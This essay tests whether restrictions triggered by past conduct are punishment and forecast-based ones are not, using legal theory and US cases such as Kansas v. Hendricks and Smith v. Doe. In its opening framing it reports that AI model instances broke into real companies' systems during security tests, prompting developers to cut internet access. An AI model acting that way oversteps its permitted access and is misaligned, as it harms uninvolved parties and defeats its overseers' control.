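# Restraint After Past Conduct and Restraint on Forecast Risk

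## The claim, and the distinction needed to test it

A restriction is a limit that someone with power over an agent sets on what it may do or where. Courts set bail conditions, medical boards suspend doctors, health officers order quarantines, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies decide which of their systems may use the internet and which the public may use. Some restrictions follow something the agent did, and others rest on a forecast of what it might do. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued, mostly about criminal offenders, over which of these restrictions count as punishment. The answer matters because legal systems hold punishment to stricter rules than other burdens. For example, the United States Constitution bars retroactive punishment, so a legislature that lengthens the sentence for burglary cannot apply the change to burglaries committed before it, but the legislature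 has much more freedom to attach new safety rules to old convictions.

The same question arises for AI. A model is a trained AI system, and an instance is one running copy of it, so thousands of instances of a single model may be at work at once. Suppose that during a security test an instance breaks into the computers of a real company unconnected to the test, as happened more than once in 2026. The developer responds by cutting off internet access for every instance of that model. Now suppose that another developer has a model that has never broken into anything, but finds that it could if someone asked. This puts the model past the developer's capability threshold, the level of tested or presumed ability at which extra restrictions apply, so the developer withholds it from the public.

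On one view, the model that broke in is undergoing punishment and the model that has done nothing is not. The reasoning is that a restriction conditioned on past conduct looks backward, as punishment does, while a restriction based on predicted harm looks forward. This is really two claims:

- **A.** A conduct-triggered restriction (one that applies only to agents that, according to the restricting party, have done some specified thing) is always punishment.
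- **B.** A forecast-based restriction (one that the restricting party justifies by predicted harm, whether or not the agent has done anything wrong) is never punishment.

Someone could accept either claim without the other. For instance, a person who thinks that locking people up on a forecast is merely punishment in advance can accept A and reject B. Since the claims contain the words "always" and "never", one good counterexample would refute either.

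### The argument from the word "punish"

Paul Robinson, an American scholar of criminal law, argued for B in 2001 from the meanings of the words. To punish someone is to make them undergo pain, loss or suffering for a crime or other wrong, so punishment can exist only in relation to a past wrong. To call someone dangerous is to describe a threat of future harm. A state can therefore restrain, detain or incapacitate a dangerous person, but it cannot logically "punish" dangerousness.

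Robinson complained that American legislatures had turned the criminal courts into a means of controlling dangerous people while still calling the result criminal justice. His examples included "three strikes" laws, which authorise life sentences for repeat offenders, and rules that let prosecutors try younger juveniles as adults. He was not defending preventive restrictions in general. He thought that preventing future crime was a laudable aim but that the criminal justice system was the wrong way to pursue it.

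The argument looks strong for a model that has done nothing. If its developer called the decision to withhold it a punishment, the developer could not say what the model had done to deserve it.

This is still an argument about a word. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called relying too heavily on this kind of point a "definitional stop". If someone asks why the state should not lock up innocent people when doing so would reduce crime, replying that this would not be "punishment" does not answer the question. B could therefore be true without settling whether a given forecast-based restriction is fair. Husak (2011), in *Lifting the Cloak*, argues that, on the views of criminal law he favours, it is hard to find a serious principled objection to preventive detention that does not also apply to state punishment. The legal scholar Mayson (2015), in *Collateral Consequences and the Preventive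 State*, thinks American courts' refusal to call most conviction-based restrictions punishment was right, or at least defensible, but that they were wrong to assume such restrictions must then be benign.

### The minimalist conception and the Alaska register

A is more plausible than its blunt wording suggests. It follows directly from what Hoskins calls the minimalist conception of punishment in *Collateral Legal Consequences and Criminal Sentencing*. On this conception, any burden that a legal authority imposes on people as a consequence of an offence it believes they committed is punishment. Hoskins rejects this conception, but he finds it in the work of the philosopher Michael Cholbi and in the reasoning of some judges.

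Its appeal is clearest in the case of people who have served their sentences. About eight percent of American adults have a felony conviction, by Mayson's figures, and the law may bar them from public housing, many occupations, voting and student loans. Legislatures call these measures civil, and courts have almost uniformly accepted the label. Under a definition that ignores labels, calling a measure civil would not keep it from counting as punishment. In 2016 Frederic Block, a federal judge, sentenced a defendant to a year of probation, with six months of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, when the sentencing guidelines recommended 33 to 41 months in prison. He gave the lighter sentence because he regarded the legal disabilities that awaited her as further punishment.

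Justice John Paul Stevens made the point most sharply in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith et al. v. Doe et al.* (2003). A 1994 Alaska law requires sex offenders and child kidnappers to register their address, workplace, vehicle and many other details with the authorities. People with one conviction for a non-aggravated sex offence must report yearly for 15 years, and those with an aggravated offence or a second conviction must report quarterly for life. The state publishes most of the information online, including a photograph. The law also covers people convicted before it existed. Two of them, identified as John Doe I and John Doe II, had pleaded no contest to sexually abusing children, left prison in 1990 and completed rehabilitation programmes. They argued that Alaska was punishing them retroactively.

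The majority disagreed. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote its opinion, first concluded that the legislature intended to protect the public. The legislators had found that sex offenders pose a high risk of reoffending. He then considered whether the law's effects were so punitive that they overrode this intention, which the Court requires "the clearest proof" to establish. The factors that courts weigh at this stage include whether a rule applies only to people who acted with a guilty state of mind, and whether the conduct it covers is already a crime. Kennedy gave these two factors little weight, though an advocate of A would give them a great deal. He wrote that the register's restriction to past crimes was "a necessary beginning point", because the law was concerned with reoffending, and only someone who has offended can reoffend. The state also did not have to assess each person separately.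 It could treat a conviction as evidence of risk for a whole category of people, much as New York had done in the 1890s when it barred doctors with felony convictions from practising.

Stevens disagreed. In his view a sanction is punishment if the state imposes it on everyone who commits the offence and on nobody else, and if it severely impairs their liberty. He distinguished the doctors because, although a conviction was enough to cost a doctor the right to practise, so was incompetence. He distinguished the civil commitment of sexual offenders in Kansas because a conviction alone did not suffice there, and the state also had to show a mental abnormality or personality disorder. In Alaska a conviction was both sufficient and necessary.

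Hoskins treats this as essentially the minimalist conception, but Stevens's test is narrower and gives A only partial support. It counts a burden as punishment only if the burden is heavy and the authority does not also impose it on agents that have done nothing. If a developer cuts off internet access for any model that breaks into a real system, and also for any model above a capability threshold, neither measure is punishment by this test, although a break-in triggers the first. Stevens also did not think that calling the register punishment was enough to condemn it. He would have allowed Alaska to impose it, as part of the sentence, on people who committed their crimes after the law took effect.

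Justice David Souter was the least certain of those who voted with the majority. He thought that by relying on past crime, the law probably covered a significant number of people who posed no real threat, and that this added to the suspicion that the state's real purpose was to revisit old crimes. He found the evidence roughly balanced and upheld the law only because courts presume that a state's laws are constitutional. Souter treated the conviction as fallible evidence of the legislature's purpose, which seems better than either of the other approaches.

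### Trigger, ground and purpose

Kennedy and Stevens disagreed about the role that the conviction played in the law, not about whom the law covered. Three terms help describe the disagreement. The *trigger* of a restriction is the fact or event that brings it into force. Its *ground* is what the restricting party relies on to justify it, such as guilt or danger. Its *purpose* is what the restricting party means to achieve.

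The last two terms, ground and purpose, separate two senses of the word "for". On Hart's definition, punishment must be for an offence and must fall on an actual or supposed offender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* has nearly the same formula: "on a supposed offender for a supposed crime". But people also say that punishment is for deterrence or for the protection of the public. In a passage that Mayson quotes, the philosopher Douglas Husak distinguishes what the state punishes *in virtue of* from what it punishes *in order to* achieve. The first is the ground and the second is the purpose. Husak holds that the state punishes in virtue of a past crime and, at least partly, in order to prevent future ones. The trigger is separate from the ground, because the event that sets off a restriction need not be what justifies it.

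| Restriction | Trigger | Ground | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison term for theft | Conviction | The thief's guilt | Deterring theft |
| Quarantine of a traveller | Arrival from a region with an outbreak | Chance of infection | Stopping the disease |
| Alaska's register, as Kennedy saw it | Conviction | Risk of reoffending | Public safety |
| Alaska's register, as Stevens saw it | Conviction | The crime | Retribution and deterrence |

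The table also shows why "backward-looking" is a poor test. The term could describe a restraint's trigger (a past event), its ground (a past wrong) or its purpose (to redress something past). The quarantine is backward-looking only in its trigger, since the traveller's journey is over and nobody blames him for it. The prison term is backward-looking in its trigger and ground, but its purpose lies in the future. Mayson similarly objects to the usual contrast between backward-looking punishment and forward-looking prevention, because punishment can serve preventive goals and the threat of it is itself a preventive measure.

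If a past trigger were enough to make a restriction punishment, the restriction in B would be punishment too, since the developer withholds its model because of a past test result. Presumably the defender of A means only past *conduct* or past *wrongdoing*. But a break-in can be the reason for a restriction because it was wrong, or because it is evidence of what the model will do next, and the term "backward-looking" does not distinguish between these reasons.

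How much this matters depends on the definition of punishment. This report's working definition, which closely follows Mayson's, is that punishment is a burden imposed on an agent as the supposedly just consequence of its culpable wrongdoing, where culpability means blameworthiness for a wrong the agent could have avoided. On this definition, whether a burden is punishment depends on the ground for imposing it. The word "supposedly" covers mistakes. A court that honestly convicts an innocent person still punishes her, because it imposes the burden on the ground that she is guilty.

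There are rival definitions of punishment. On the minimalist conception, a measure counts as punishment almost entirely because a past offence triggered it. Hoskins requires that the authority intend the measure to be burdensome and to convey censure, and he defends this with counterexamples to the minimalist conception that the next section takes up. Husak, in *Retribution in Criminal Theory*, doubts that an entirely adequate definition exists, though he suggests that the authority must aim at hardship and not merely cause it as a side effect of some other goal. He also expects borderline cases with no right answer. This is awkward for courts, because telling a man that registration is somewhat like punishment does not settle whether the state owes him a trial.

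The working definition moves attention from the trigger to the ground, but this does not quite defeat A at the outset. A defender of A can accept the definition and reply that whoever singles out past offenders is relying on their guilt, whatever the official explanation. Souter had this kind of suspicion about Alaska. The reply is about the motives and reasoning of the people who impose restrictions, so it needs evidence. A similar doubt applies to B, because Robinson's argument covers restrictions that really do rest on danger, and an authority may talk of danger when its reason is blame.

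The two claims are also in tension. Alaska's register, as Kennedy described it, is triggered by past conduct and based on a forecast, so it is punishment by A but not by B. Anyone who wants to keep both claims has to deny that such a restriction can exist, which means insisting that an authority can never use past conduct purely as evidence of risk. The model that broke into a real company raises the same difficulty. The break-in is the undisputed trigger, but the ground for the restriction might be that the model did wrong, or that a model that has done this once is more likely than others to do it again. Either way, every instance loses its internet access, and the developer could give the same short public explanation.

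## What past conduct can be doing in a restriction

An authority can burden someone because of what he did without punishing him. Hoskins gives three examples, which he uses against the minimalist conception of punishment. In the first, a civil court orders a careless defendant to pay for the damage she caused. She bears this burden because she failed to take the care the law demands, but nobody calls it punishment. Civil courts that want to punish can award punitive damages on top of compensation, and the minimalist has trouble explaining the difference. In the second, the police take stolen goods from a thief and return them to their owner. If nothing else happened to the thief, it would be odd to call this his punishment. In the third, a man commits a crime but is not to blame because of a cognitive disorder, and the state confines him because he is dangerous.

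Hoskins's explanation is that none of these authorities has the two intentions he requires for punishment, to burden and to censure. The police would take the stolen goods just as readily from an innocent buyer, and the practice would work just as well if people did not mind handing them back. By contrast, prison terms would fail as punishment if people regarded prison as a luxury. Hoskins thinks this also explains why legal systems take such care not to punish the innocent. A court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt before it can impose even a small criminal fine, while governments impose taxes and pandemic lockdowns, which can be much more burdensome, on people who have done nothing wrong.

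The philosopher Bill Wringe objects that if punishment must aim to make people suffer, the state has failed whenever a masochist enjoys his sentence, and might then be entitled to try something worse. He would count as punishment any treatment that a typical person in the offender's position would find burdensome, whether or not the state intends the burden. Hoskins replies that the state could simply intend treatment of that kind, and so would not have failed with the masochist. Hoskins's reply seems right, but the dispute does not much affect the three examples.

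A minimalist could try to repair his definition by saying that carelessness is usually not a crime, and that a man who is not to blame has committed no real offence. The thief is a harder case, since he is guilty of a crime and loses the goods because he stole them. The minimalist might answer that the police act because the thief has someone else's property, not because he stole it. But this gives Hoskins what he needs, because the minimalist is now asking what the theft contributes to the decision, not just whether there was a theft.

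So claim A, that a conduct-triggered restriction is always punishment, is false. But these examples are easy. Nobody suspects the police of returning a bicycle out of revenge, while people do suspect a similar motive behind Alaska's register of sex offenders. Harder cases require asking what role the past conduct plays. It could be a ground for blame, evidence of future risk, a choice the agent made after fair warning, an act that forfeited a right, or merely what brought him to someone's attention.

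### Blame

Suppose a judge bans a driver from the road for two years as part of a sentence for drunk driving, and sets the length of the ban by how badly the driver behaved. On the working definition this is punishment, because the judge's ground is the driver's guilt. It is still punishment if the judge's only purpose is to keep drunk drivers off the road. Now suppose the licensing agency withdraws the licence of a man who had a seizure at the wheel. He also loses his licence because of something that happened while he was driving, but nobody blames him for it. According to Mayson, a state that punishes claims its authority from a judgment of past culpability, while a state that restrains someone preventively claims it from a judgment of future risk.

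### Evidence of future risk

Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), distinguishes two ways a criminal charge can matter when a court decides whether to hold a defendant before trial. The charge can be evidence of danger, since people facing certain charges may be more dangerous than average. It can also matter morally, because there is some probability that the defendant did something wrong and is responsible for it.

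Mayson accepts that courts may use a charge as evidence. Many American courts use a statistical tool called the Public Safety Assessment, and a defendant whom it flags as high risk for violence has an 8.6 percent chance of rearrest on a violent charge within six months. That estimate is based partly on the current charge, so the charge adds no further evidence of risk. If somebody who faces no charge has the same chance of arrest for violence, the state has no evidential reason to treat the two people differently. Mayson's parity principle, which the next section applies, rests on this point.

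The best-known judicial statement of the evidential role is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). Leroy Hendricks had served nearly ten years for taking "indecent liberties" with two 13-year-old boys and was about to move to a halfway house. Kansas had just passed a law allowing courts to commit "sexually violent predators" to secure institutions after their prison terms, and he was the first person it was used on. His record of abusing children went back to 1955. In 1965 a state psychiatric hospital discharged him as safe to be at large, and shortly afterwards he assaulted two more children. At his commitment trial he agreed with the diagnosis of paedophilia, said he could not control the urge when he was "stressed out", and said the only sure way to keep from abusing children again was "to die". The jury unanimously found that he was a sexually violent predator.

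The Court held by five votes to four that Hendricks's confinement was not punishment. It reasoned that Kansas used past crimes "solely for evidentiary purposes", and several features of the law supported this. The law did not require a conviction, since it also covered people found unfit for trial or not guilty by reason of insanity. The state had to prove a present mental abnormality or personality disorder as well as past conduct. Each commitment order lasted at most a year, and the state had to release Hendricks once he was no longer dangerous.

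Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, did not dispute that a state may commit people who are mentally ill and dangerous. But some features of the Kansas law, especially its delay of treatment until the prison term was nearly over, convinced him that it was "an effort to inflict further punishment" on Hendricks. So the justices mostly agreed that past conduct can serve purely as evidence, but disagreed about whether Kansas was using it that way. The majority's case seems fairly strong as applied to Hendricks himself, since it would be hard to find better evidence of risk than his own testimony.

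A century earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had accepted a much looser use of evidence in *Hawker v. New York* (1898), when it upheld New York's ban on doctors with felony convictions. A doctor convicted before the law passed argued that the ban punished him a second time. The Court disagreed, holding that a state may require good character of its doctors as well as learning, and may treat a conviction as "conclusive evidence" that good character is missing.

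Using past conduct as evidence is not punitive, but *Hawker* is a doubtful example of it for two reasons. First, other evidence can normally outweigh a piece of evidence, but a conclusive rule leaves the doctor no way to reply, even if he has practised blamelessly for twenty years. A state could defend the rule as an approximation that saves it from assessing each doctor, as the Court later defended Alaska's register. Second, the word "character" is ambiguous. A legislature might want doctors of good character because it predicts that bad ones will harm their patients, or because it thinks that a felon does not deserve to be a doctor, which is close to blame.

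### Fair warning

Hart described criminal law as a "choosing system". On his view, as Mayson summarises it, the law should forbid the state to interfere with people's liberty unless they have chosen to break a rule. If people know the consequences of breaking a rule and break it anyway, the state can fairly enforce those consequences. Many countries run their driving licences partly like this. Each offence adds points to a driver's record, and a driver who reaches the limit loses the licence, so someone close to the limit knows that one more speeding offence will mean losing it.

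An authority that gives fair warning can answer the complaint "you had no right to spring this on me", but it still has to justify imposing the consequence at all. A library that burned the furniture of anyone who returned a book late would be wrong to do so even if it had announced the rule in advance. Whether a restriction is punitive depends on the authority's reason for imposing it. A points system that takes bad drivers off the road as retribution for their offences is punitive. A club that needs a quorum, and so drops members who miss three meetings, is not punishing them, even though it warned them and their own conduct triggered the rule.

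Alaska and New York could not rely on fair warning when they applied their laws to people convicted before those laws were passed. Mayson considers extending Hart's idea to pretrial detention by treating detention as a known consequence of a criminal charge. But although people choose whether to commit crimes, they do not choose whether a prosecutor charges them. Fewer than 70 percent of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction, and defendants who committed no crime never made the choice that is supposed to make their detention fair.

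### Forfeiture

Many people find it disturbing to lock up someone who has broken no law, however dangerous he is. Corrado (1996), in *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey*, traces the feeling to the notion that a person who can still choose and act freely "has not yet forfeited his right to do so". He admits that it is hard to give this notion any meaning without resorting to platitude. Still, it suggests that a person could forfeit the right by acting badly enough.

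Forfeiture theories develop this suggestion. Forfeiture is the loss, through wrongdoing, of a right that would otherwise forbid a restriction. On this view, wrongdoing removes the agent's objection to restraint, and the danger he poses is the reason for it. The state must therefore leave alone an equally dangerous man who has done nothing, and it has no reason to restrain a man who has forfeited his protection but is harmless.

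In some restrictions, past wrongdoing matters even if it adds nothing to what the authority knows about the risk, yet desert is not the reason for the restraint, at least not directly. This is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that conduct can trigger restraint without the restraint being punishment. Alschuler, Walen and Ferzan develop the idea in ways that lead to different verdicts.

Albert Alschuler, a scholar of criminal law, suggests that a court may preventively detain a defendant awaiting trial if it can conclude, on evidence that is imperfect but the best available, that the defendant "has abused his freedom by committing a serious crime". Mayson objects that this relies on guilt that no one has yet proved. In *In re Winship* (1970), which concerned a juvenile court, the Supreme Court held that the state may not expose a person to the stigma of a criminal finding and to possible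 confinement without proof beyond reasonable doubt. Mayson grants the possible replies that *Winship* was about final verdicts and that a short detention perhaps needs less proof.

But a defender of Alschuler would still have to say which crimes count, how much proof the court needs and how much restraint each crime allows. Some shoplifters are more dangerous than some murderers. If a shoplifter forfeits less than a murderer does, the state will have to release a dangerous shoplifter whom it could have held if he had killed someone. If they forfeit the same amount, the seriousness of the wrong no longer seems to matter under the theory.

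After a conviction, guilt is no longer unproven, and Alec Walen, another legal theorist, considers this case. *A punitive precondition for preventive detention* (2011) starts from the premise that a state owes its citizens a presumption that they will obey the law. It must treat them as free agents who can do what is right, not as potentially dangerous animals, and hold them to account if they do wrong. This is why people are normally immune from long-term preventive detention. But someone who commits a very serious crime, or a string of serious ones, no longer deserves the presumption. He loses the immunity for some period as part of his punishment. Walen calls this the "lost status view".

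Suppose a court sentences a man to 10 years in prison and removes his immunity for 15. When he leaves prison, the state may detain him for up to five more years if he is dangerous. After that he regains the immunity, and the state must treat him like everyone else, even if he still seems dangerous. Walen intends proportionality to limit the loss, and he contrasts his view with indefinite sentencing. His *Unified Theory of Detention* (2011) applies the same idea to suspected terrorists. If people can control whether they harm others, and the police and courts can deal with them in the ordinary way, the state may detain them long-term only after a crime for which prison or the loss of immunity is fitting.

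Walen's view would be a problem for Kansas. Hendricks's exposure to further detention was not part of the sentence he received in the 1980s, because the law did not yet exist. If that exposure is punishment, the state cannot add it ten years later. Kansas could reply that Walen's rule does not protect someone like Hendricks, who testified that he could not control himself. But Kansas would then be relying on his condition, and his crimes would again serve as evidence.

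For the man in his eleventh year of confinement, the loss of immunity is punishment, because the court imposed it as the just consequence of his crime. The detention itself rests on his present danger, and the state would have no reason for it if he became harmless, so only the loss of immunity seems to be punitive. The detained man may see little difference, since someone equally dangerous without his conviction would be at home. Walen therefore gives a partial defence of claim A. He holds that the state may detain a responsible person for a long time because he is dangerous, but only if it has punished him first.

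Ferzan (2011), in *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, models forfeiture on self-defence instead. In her view, the state can punish responsible people for crimes and confine people who are mentally ill, but it has no good way to restrain a responsible person who is on the way to committing a crime. Suppose a man has chosen a victim, learned her routine and bought a rifle. Legislatures tend to create offences of preparation for such cases, and the state then uses these to imprison people who deserve little or no punishment. Ferzan would rather say openly that the state is stopping the man. She argues that just as a culpable attacker's conduct gives his victim the right to respond with force, beginning a course of criminal conduct gives the state a right to interfere. She calls this "liability to preventive interference".

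A woman who shoves away an attacker is not punishing him. She may use only the force she needs, and if he trips and knocks himself out before she touches him, she may not kick him. Ferzan applies these limits to the state, which would have to show that its restraint is reasonable and necessary. In later work she also argues that the state should have to prove the person's culpability beyond reasonable doubt.

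The culpability requirement makes the verdict on Ferzan difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* explains that, on her account, someone who poses an unjust threat becomes liable to defensive harm only if he is blameworthy for it. A familiar test case is a careful driver whose car goes out of control through no fault of her own and heads for a pedestrian. On Ferzan's account the driver keeps her right against harm, but some philosophers think she loses it. If they are right, a person can forfeit protection without being blameworthy. Mayson wrote in 2015 that only blameworthy conduct can forfeit rights, but she withdrew this in *Dangerous Defendants* and now allows that forfeiture could work regardless of fault.

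Even if Ferzan is right that blame is necessary, the restraint she describes is probably not punishment. The state judges the man culpable to answer his objection to being stopped, and the amount of restraint depends on the threat, not on what he deserves. The restraint is even more clearly not punishment on Hoskins's definition, because the state does not intend to burden or censure him. A critic could say that an official finding of culpability beyond reasonable doubt is censure, whatever the state does next. That is a reasonable worry about how such a system would work in practice, and it is one reason to treat Ferzan's restraint as a close case.

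The legal philosopher R.A. Duff offers a milder idea that people sometimes confuse with forfeiture. On his view, citizens owe one another "civic trust", so a person whose trustworthiness comes into question owes the others some reassurance. Suppose a club's accounts do not balance. The members might ask the treasurer to have someone else sign the cheques for a while. It would be unreasonable of her to refuse, even though they are not punishing her and she has not lost any rights. Duff thinks this duty can justify restraining defendants who have shown that they are likely to abscond or obstruct justice.

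Mayson considers extending this duty of reassurance to defendants who merely seem dangerous. If apparent risk alone creates the duty, however, a defendant owes no more reassurance than an equally risky person who faces no charge. A defendant owes more only if the duty comes from a culpable choice, and then the argument again depends on unproven guilt. Duff himself refuses to extend the duty to preventive detention. He thinks the law should leave responsible people free to decide whether to obey it, and should coerce them only once they embark on a crime. He does not discuss lighter restraints such as electronic monitoring, where the idea of reassurance seems to fit best.

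### Notice

Suppose a police officer stops a man for speeding and discovers that he cannot read a number plate ten metres away. The man loses his licence. He would not have lost it that day if he had not been speeding, because the speeding brought him to the attention of someone who could act. But the speeding is neither the ground for the decision nor evidence about his eyesight.

Past conduct can put the state on notice that a person is dangerous, and this notice often seems more important than it is. Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen argue that when the state releases a dangerous defendant from custody, it is directly responsible for any harm he then does. Mayson responds with three people held for other reasons: a nurse quarantined after treating Ebola patients, a witness detained to make her testify, and a juror isolated during deliberations. If each went home and committed a domestic assault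 the following week, nobody would blame the state for releasing them. Custody alone therefore does not make the state responsible, and an arrest differs because it may give the state evidence that a person is dangerous.

Mayson concedes that this has some force. If the state should decide whom to restrain by weighing costs and benefits, it may take fewer resources to restrain someone it has already found. But the state may have a duty to prevent harm without having the authority to detain someone to prevent it. It might have to offer the person help instead, or make the crime harder to commit.

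*The Peter Parker Problem* (Ball 2020) offers a psychological explanation of why people find it so hard to let a dangerous person go. The title refers to Spider-Man, who lets a thief run past him and later learns that the thief has killed his uncle. After a disaster, people automatically imagine how it might have been avoided. This is easier if the culprit was recently in custody ("if only the judge had kept him") than if he was one of thousands of risky people at large. People then mistake the ease of imagining the alternative for its probability. Judges who want to avoid regret therefore hold defendants "just in case", even when detention does more harm than good.

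Ball's account is plausible, but it rests on general research about such thinking, and he calls for experiments on judges specifically. If he is right, a restriction that follows an incident may involve no blame and still be a poor decision. Notice gives an authority a reason to look closely at the agent, but not to restrain it more than the closer look would justify.

### Restrictions that mix the roles

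Many real restrictions involve several of these roles at once. Mayson places them on a spectrum between punishment and prevention, and suggests that courts classify each one by whether its authority rests mainly on a judgment of culpability or of risk. A 1996 federal law, for example, barred anyone with a drug felony conviction from welfare and food stamps for life. Governments defend such bars as preventing fraud and reserving scarce money for the most deserving. If the aim is to prevent fraud, the conviction serves as evidence of risk, though it seems like weak evidence that someone will lie on a benefits form. Reserving money for the deserving comes much closer to blame. Courts have held that such bars are not punishment, but these reasons make that conclusion look doubtful.

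The table lists a separate verdict for each role. Forfeiture has two rows because Walen's and Ferzan's accounts lead to different answers, and Duff's duty has its own row because it does not involve losing a right.

| What the past conduct is doing | What it licenses | Punitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ground of blame | A burden that fits the wrong, even if the agent is now harmless | Yes |
| Evidence of future risk | The restraint that the same risk would justify in anyone | No |
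| Choice after fair warning | Enforcing an announced consequence that has some other justification | Depends on the other justification |
| Forfeiture as part of a sentence (Walen) | Exposure to preventive detention for a fixed period, and detention during it if the agent is dangerous | The exposure is; the detention is not |
| Forfeiture as in self-defence (Ferzan) | The restraint needed to stop a crime that the agent has begun to pursue | Probably not |
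| Source of a duty to reassure others (Duff) | Conditions that restore trust, short of preventive detention | No |
| Occasion for notice | A closer look at the agent | No |

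## Tests that show whether conduct or risk is the ground

An authority that restricts someone after an incident rarely explains whether the ground is the past conduct or the forecast risk, and its own officials may disagree. Anyone judging the restriction has to work out the ground from how the restriction operates. Five tests help. The first two are thought experiments that need little more than the wording of the rule. The next two examine how long the restriction lasts and what the authority has to prove. The fifth considers the authority's own account of its reasons, and it comes last because the authority controls that evidence most easily.

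### 1. Keep the act and remove the risk

One test is to suppose that the agent did the same thing but has since become harmless. If the restriction would continue anyway, danger cannot be the whole ground, and guilt is the obvious candidate for the rest. A burglar who loses the use of his legs on the first day of a five-year sentence must still serve it, but a driver who lost his licence after a seizure gets it back once his doctors conclude that the seizures have stopped.

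The most common mistake in applying these tests is to treat a blunt rule as a punitive one. A minimum driving age keeps careful fifteen-year-olds off the road along with reckless ones, but it isn't a punishment. The state uses it because testing every teenager's judgment would cost too much. A lifetime professional ban could be a similarly blunt way to reduce risk. But the ban lasts for life, while the teenager waits only a year or two, so the state has a much stronger reason to pay for an individual assessment of the professional. The longer it refuses to assess him, the harder it is to believe that the ban is based on risk.

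The test can also mislead in the other direction. Parole boards release some prisoners partly because they no longer seem dangerous, but their sentences were still punishment. A right to release may also have no effect in practice, and a restriction that never ends fails the test whether or not it is constitutional. In 2015 a federal judge, Donovan Frank, found that Minnesota had not fully discharged anyone from its civil commitment programme for sex offenders since the programme began in 1994, although state law provided for discharge. He held the programme unconstitutional, but an appeals court reversed him in 2017.

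### 2. Keep the risk and remove the act

Suppose the agent were just as dangerous but had never done what triggered the restriction. If the authority would not restrict it, the conduct must matter as more than evidence of danger.

Mayson builds her parity principle on the question of whether conduct or risk is the ground for restraint. She imagines a state that installs a risk tool at the office where people renew their driving licences. Without an interview, the tool searches administrative data, mainly criminal records, and identifies visitors who have at least a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months. The state then proposes to lock them up for a short time. Mayson expects serious opposition, yet 16 percent is about the chance of rearrest among defendants whom one Florida tool classifies as high risk. For other tools, the highest-risk group's chance of rearrest for any crime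 ranges from 10 to 42 percent, over varying periods, and one of the highest figures includes traffic cases.

The figures for violence are much lower. People whom the Public Safety Assessment flags for violence have an 8.6 percent chance of facing a new violent charge within six months, so more than nine in ten of them will not face one in that time.

Mayson argues that if a given risk does not justify locking up the driver, it does not justify locking up the defendant either. Like cases should be treated alike, and when the aim is to prevent future crime, the only relevant similarity is how dangerous people are. In 1970 the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe similarly objected that it was arbitrary to imprison one of two equally dangerous men because that man happened to be awaiting trial.

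The principle covers only restraint meant to prevent crimes unrelated to the case. A court may still hold a defendant to stop him from fleeing or frightening witnesses, because trials could not work otherwise, and it may hold a reluctant witness for the same reason. The principle does not settle how much risk, if any, justifies locking someone up, but it requires the same standard for a defendant as for a responsible person who faces no charge.

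Defendants may be more dangerous than other people on average, but this is a weak objection to parity, which compares people whose risk is already equal. The objections from forfeiture, fair warning and reassurance are more serious, though before trial they all depend on guilt that nobody has proved. Mayson does not dispute that a conviction could justify special restraint. Parity is therefore weakest after conviction, which is when many conduct-triggered restrictions apply.

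Laudan and Allen also argue that detention typically leaves guilty defendants no worse off, because courts deduct it from the eventual sentence. Mayson replies that this is true of only around 6 percent of all defendants, since roughly a quarter of American criminal cases are felonies and about 24 percent of felony defendants go to prison. Nobody can reliably identify those defendants in advance. The argument also treats detention as early punishment, and the Constitution forbids punishment before trial.

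A more practical objection is that it is cheaper to restrain someone the police have already caught. Mayson tests this with rough figures. Suppose the state wants to detain ten people, each with a 10 percent chance of committing an aggravated assault. At an estimated $40,300 each, detaining them costs $403,000, and the state can expect to prevent one assault, which costs society about $119,800. If the ten are not already in custody, the state must also find and arrest them. Mayson allows $900 each for this, which brings the total to $412,000. Dividing each total by the cost of an assault shows how many assaults the detentions would have to prevent:

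- For defendants, $403,000 ÷ $119,812 ≈ 3.36 assaults, so each of the ten would need a risk of about 33.6 percent.
- For the others, $412,000 ÷ $119,812 ≈ 3.44 assaults, so each would need a risk of about 34.4 percent.

The cost of arrest therefore matters only for people whose risk falls in a band less than one percentage point wide, and no existing tool is precise enough to identify them. The estimates are crude and leave out some of the harms of detention that are hardest to price. But the band would stay narrow under most plausible figures, because detention costs so much more than an arrest.

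A state that took parity seriously might raise its standards for defendants or, more worryingly, start detaining drivers. Mayson thinks it is unlikely to detain drivers. She sees a standard that applies to everyone as a good safeguard, because people will not set it carelessly low for themselves. This argument is only half convincing, because she also predicts that only people with a record of violence would meet a sensible threshold. If she is right, most voters could be confident that the rule would never reach them.

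Parity concerns what the state has the authority to do. A state entitled to detain both the driver and the defendant may still choose to detain only the defendant. So the test is whether an authority would claim the power to restrict an equally dangerous agent that had done nothing. The fact that it has never restricted such an agent is weaker evidence that conduct is the ground.

### 3. See whether the length follows the act or the danger

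Punishment is supposed to fit the wrong, so more serious offences normally bring longer punishments. A preventive restriction should last as long as the danger does.

In 1975 Michael Jones tried to steal a jacket from a department store in Washington, D.C. He faced at most a year in prison. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to a mental hospital. After more than a year there, he argued that the government had to release him or commit him again under the ordinary civil procedure, because it had held him longer than it could have if he had been convicted.

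In *Jones v. United States* (1983) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government could keep Jones in hospital until he regained his sanity or stopped being dangerous, even if that took longer than the sentence he might have received. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that the sentence was irrelevant because Jones had not been convicted and so could not be punished. The hospital was holding him for treatment and to protect others, and the gravity of an offence does not determine how long someone takes to recover.

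Under the test, the ground for restraining Jones is clearly risk. This did not help him, because punishment would have ended after a year. Mayson argues that limits based on desert and finality do not belong in preventive restraint, and that constant review and a duty to use the least restrictive measure that works should replace them.

The Court held that the verdict established beyond reasonable doubt that Jones had committed a criminal act, and that this was sufficient evidence of continuing danger, even though the act was attempted shoplifting. At his hearings, Jones had to prove that he was fit for release. Danger was therefore the official ground for his confinement, but the government had to show very little of it. Justice Stevens, in dissent, would have let the verdict justify confinement for up to the one-year maximum sentence, and then required the government to justify any further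 confinement with clear and convincing evidence.

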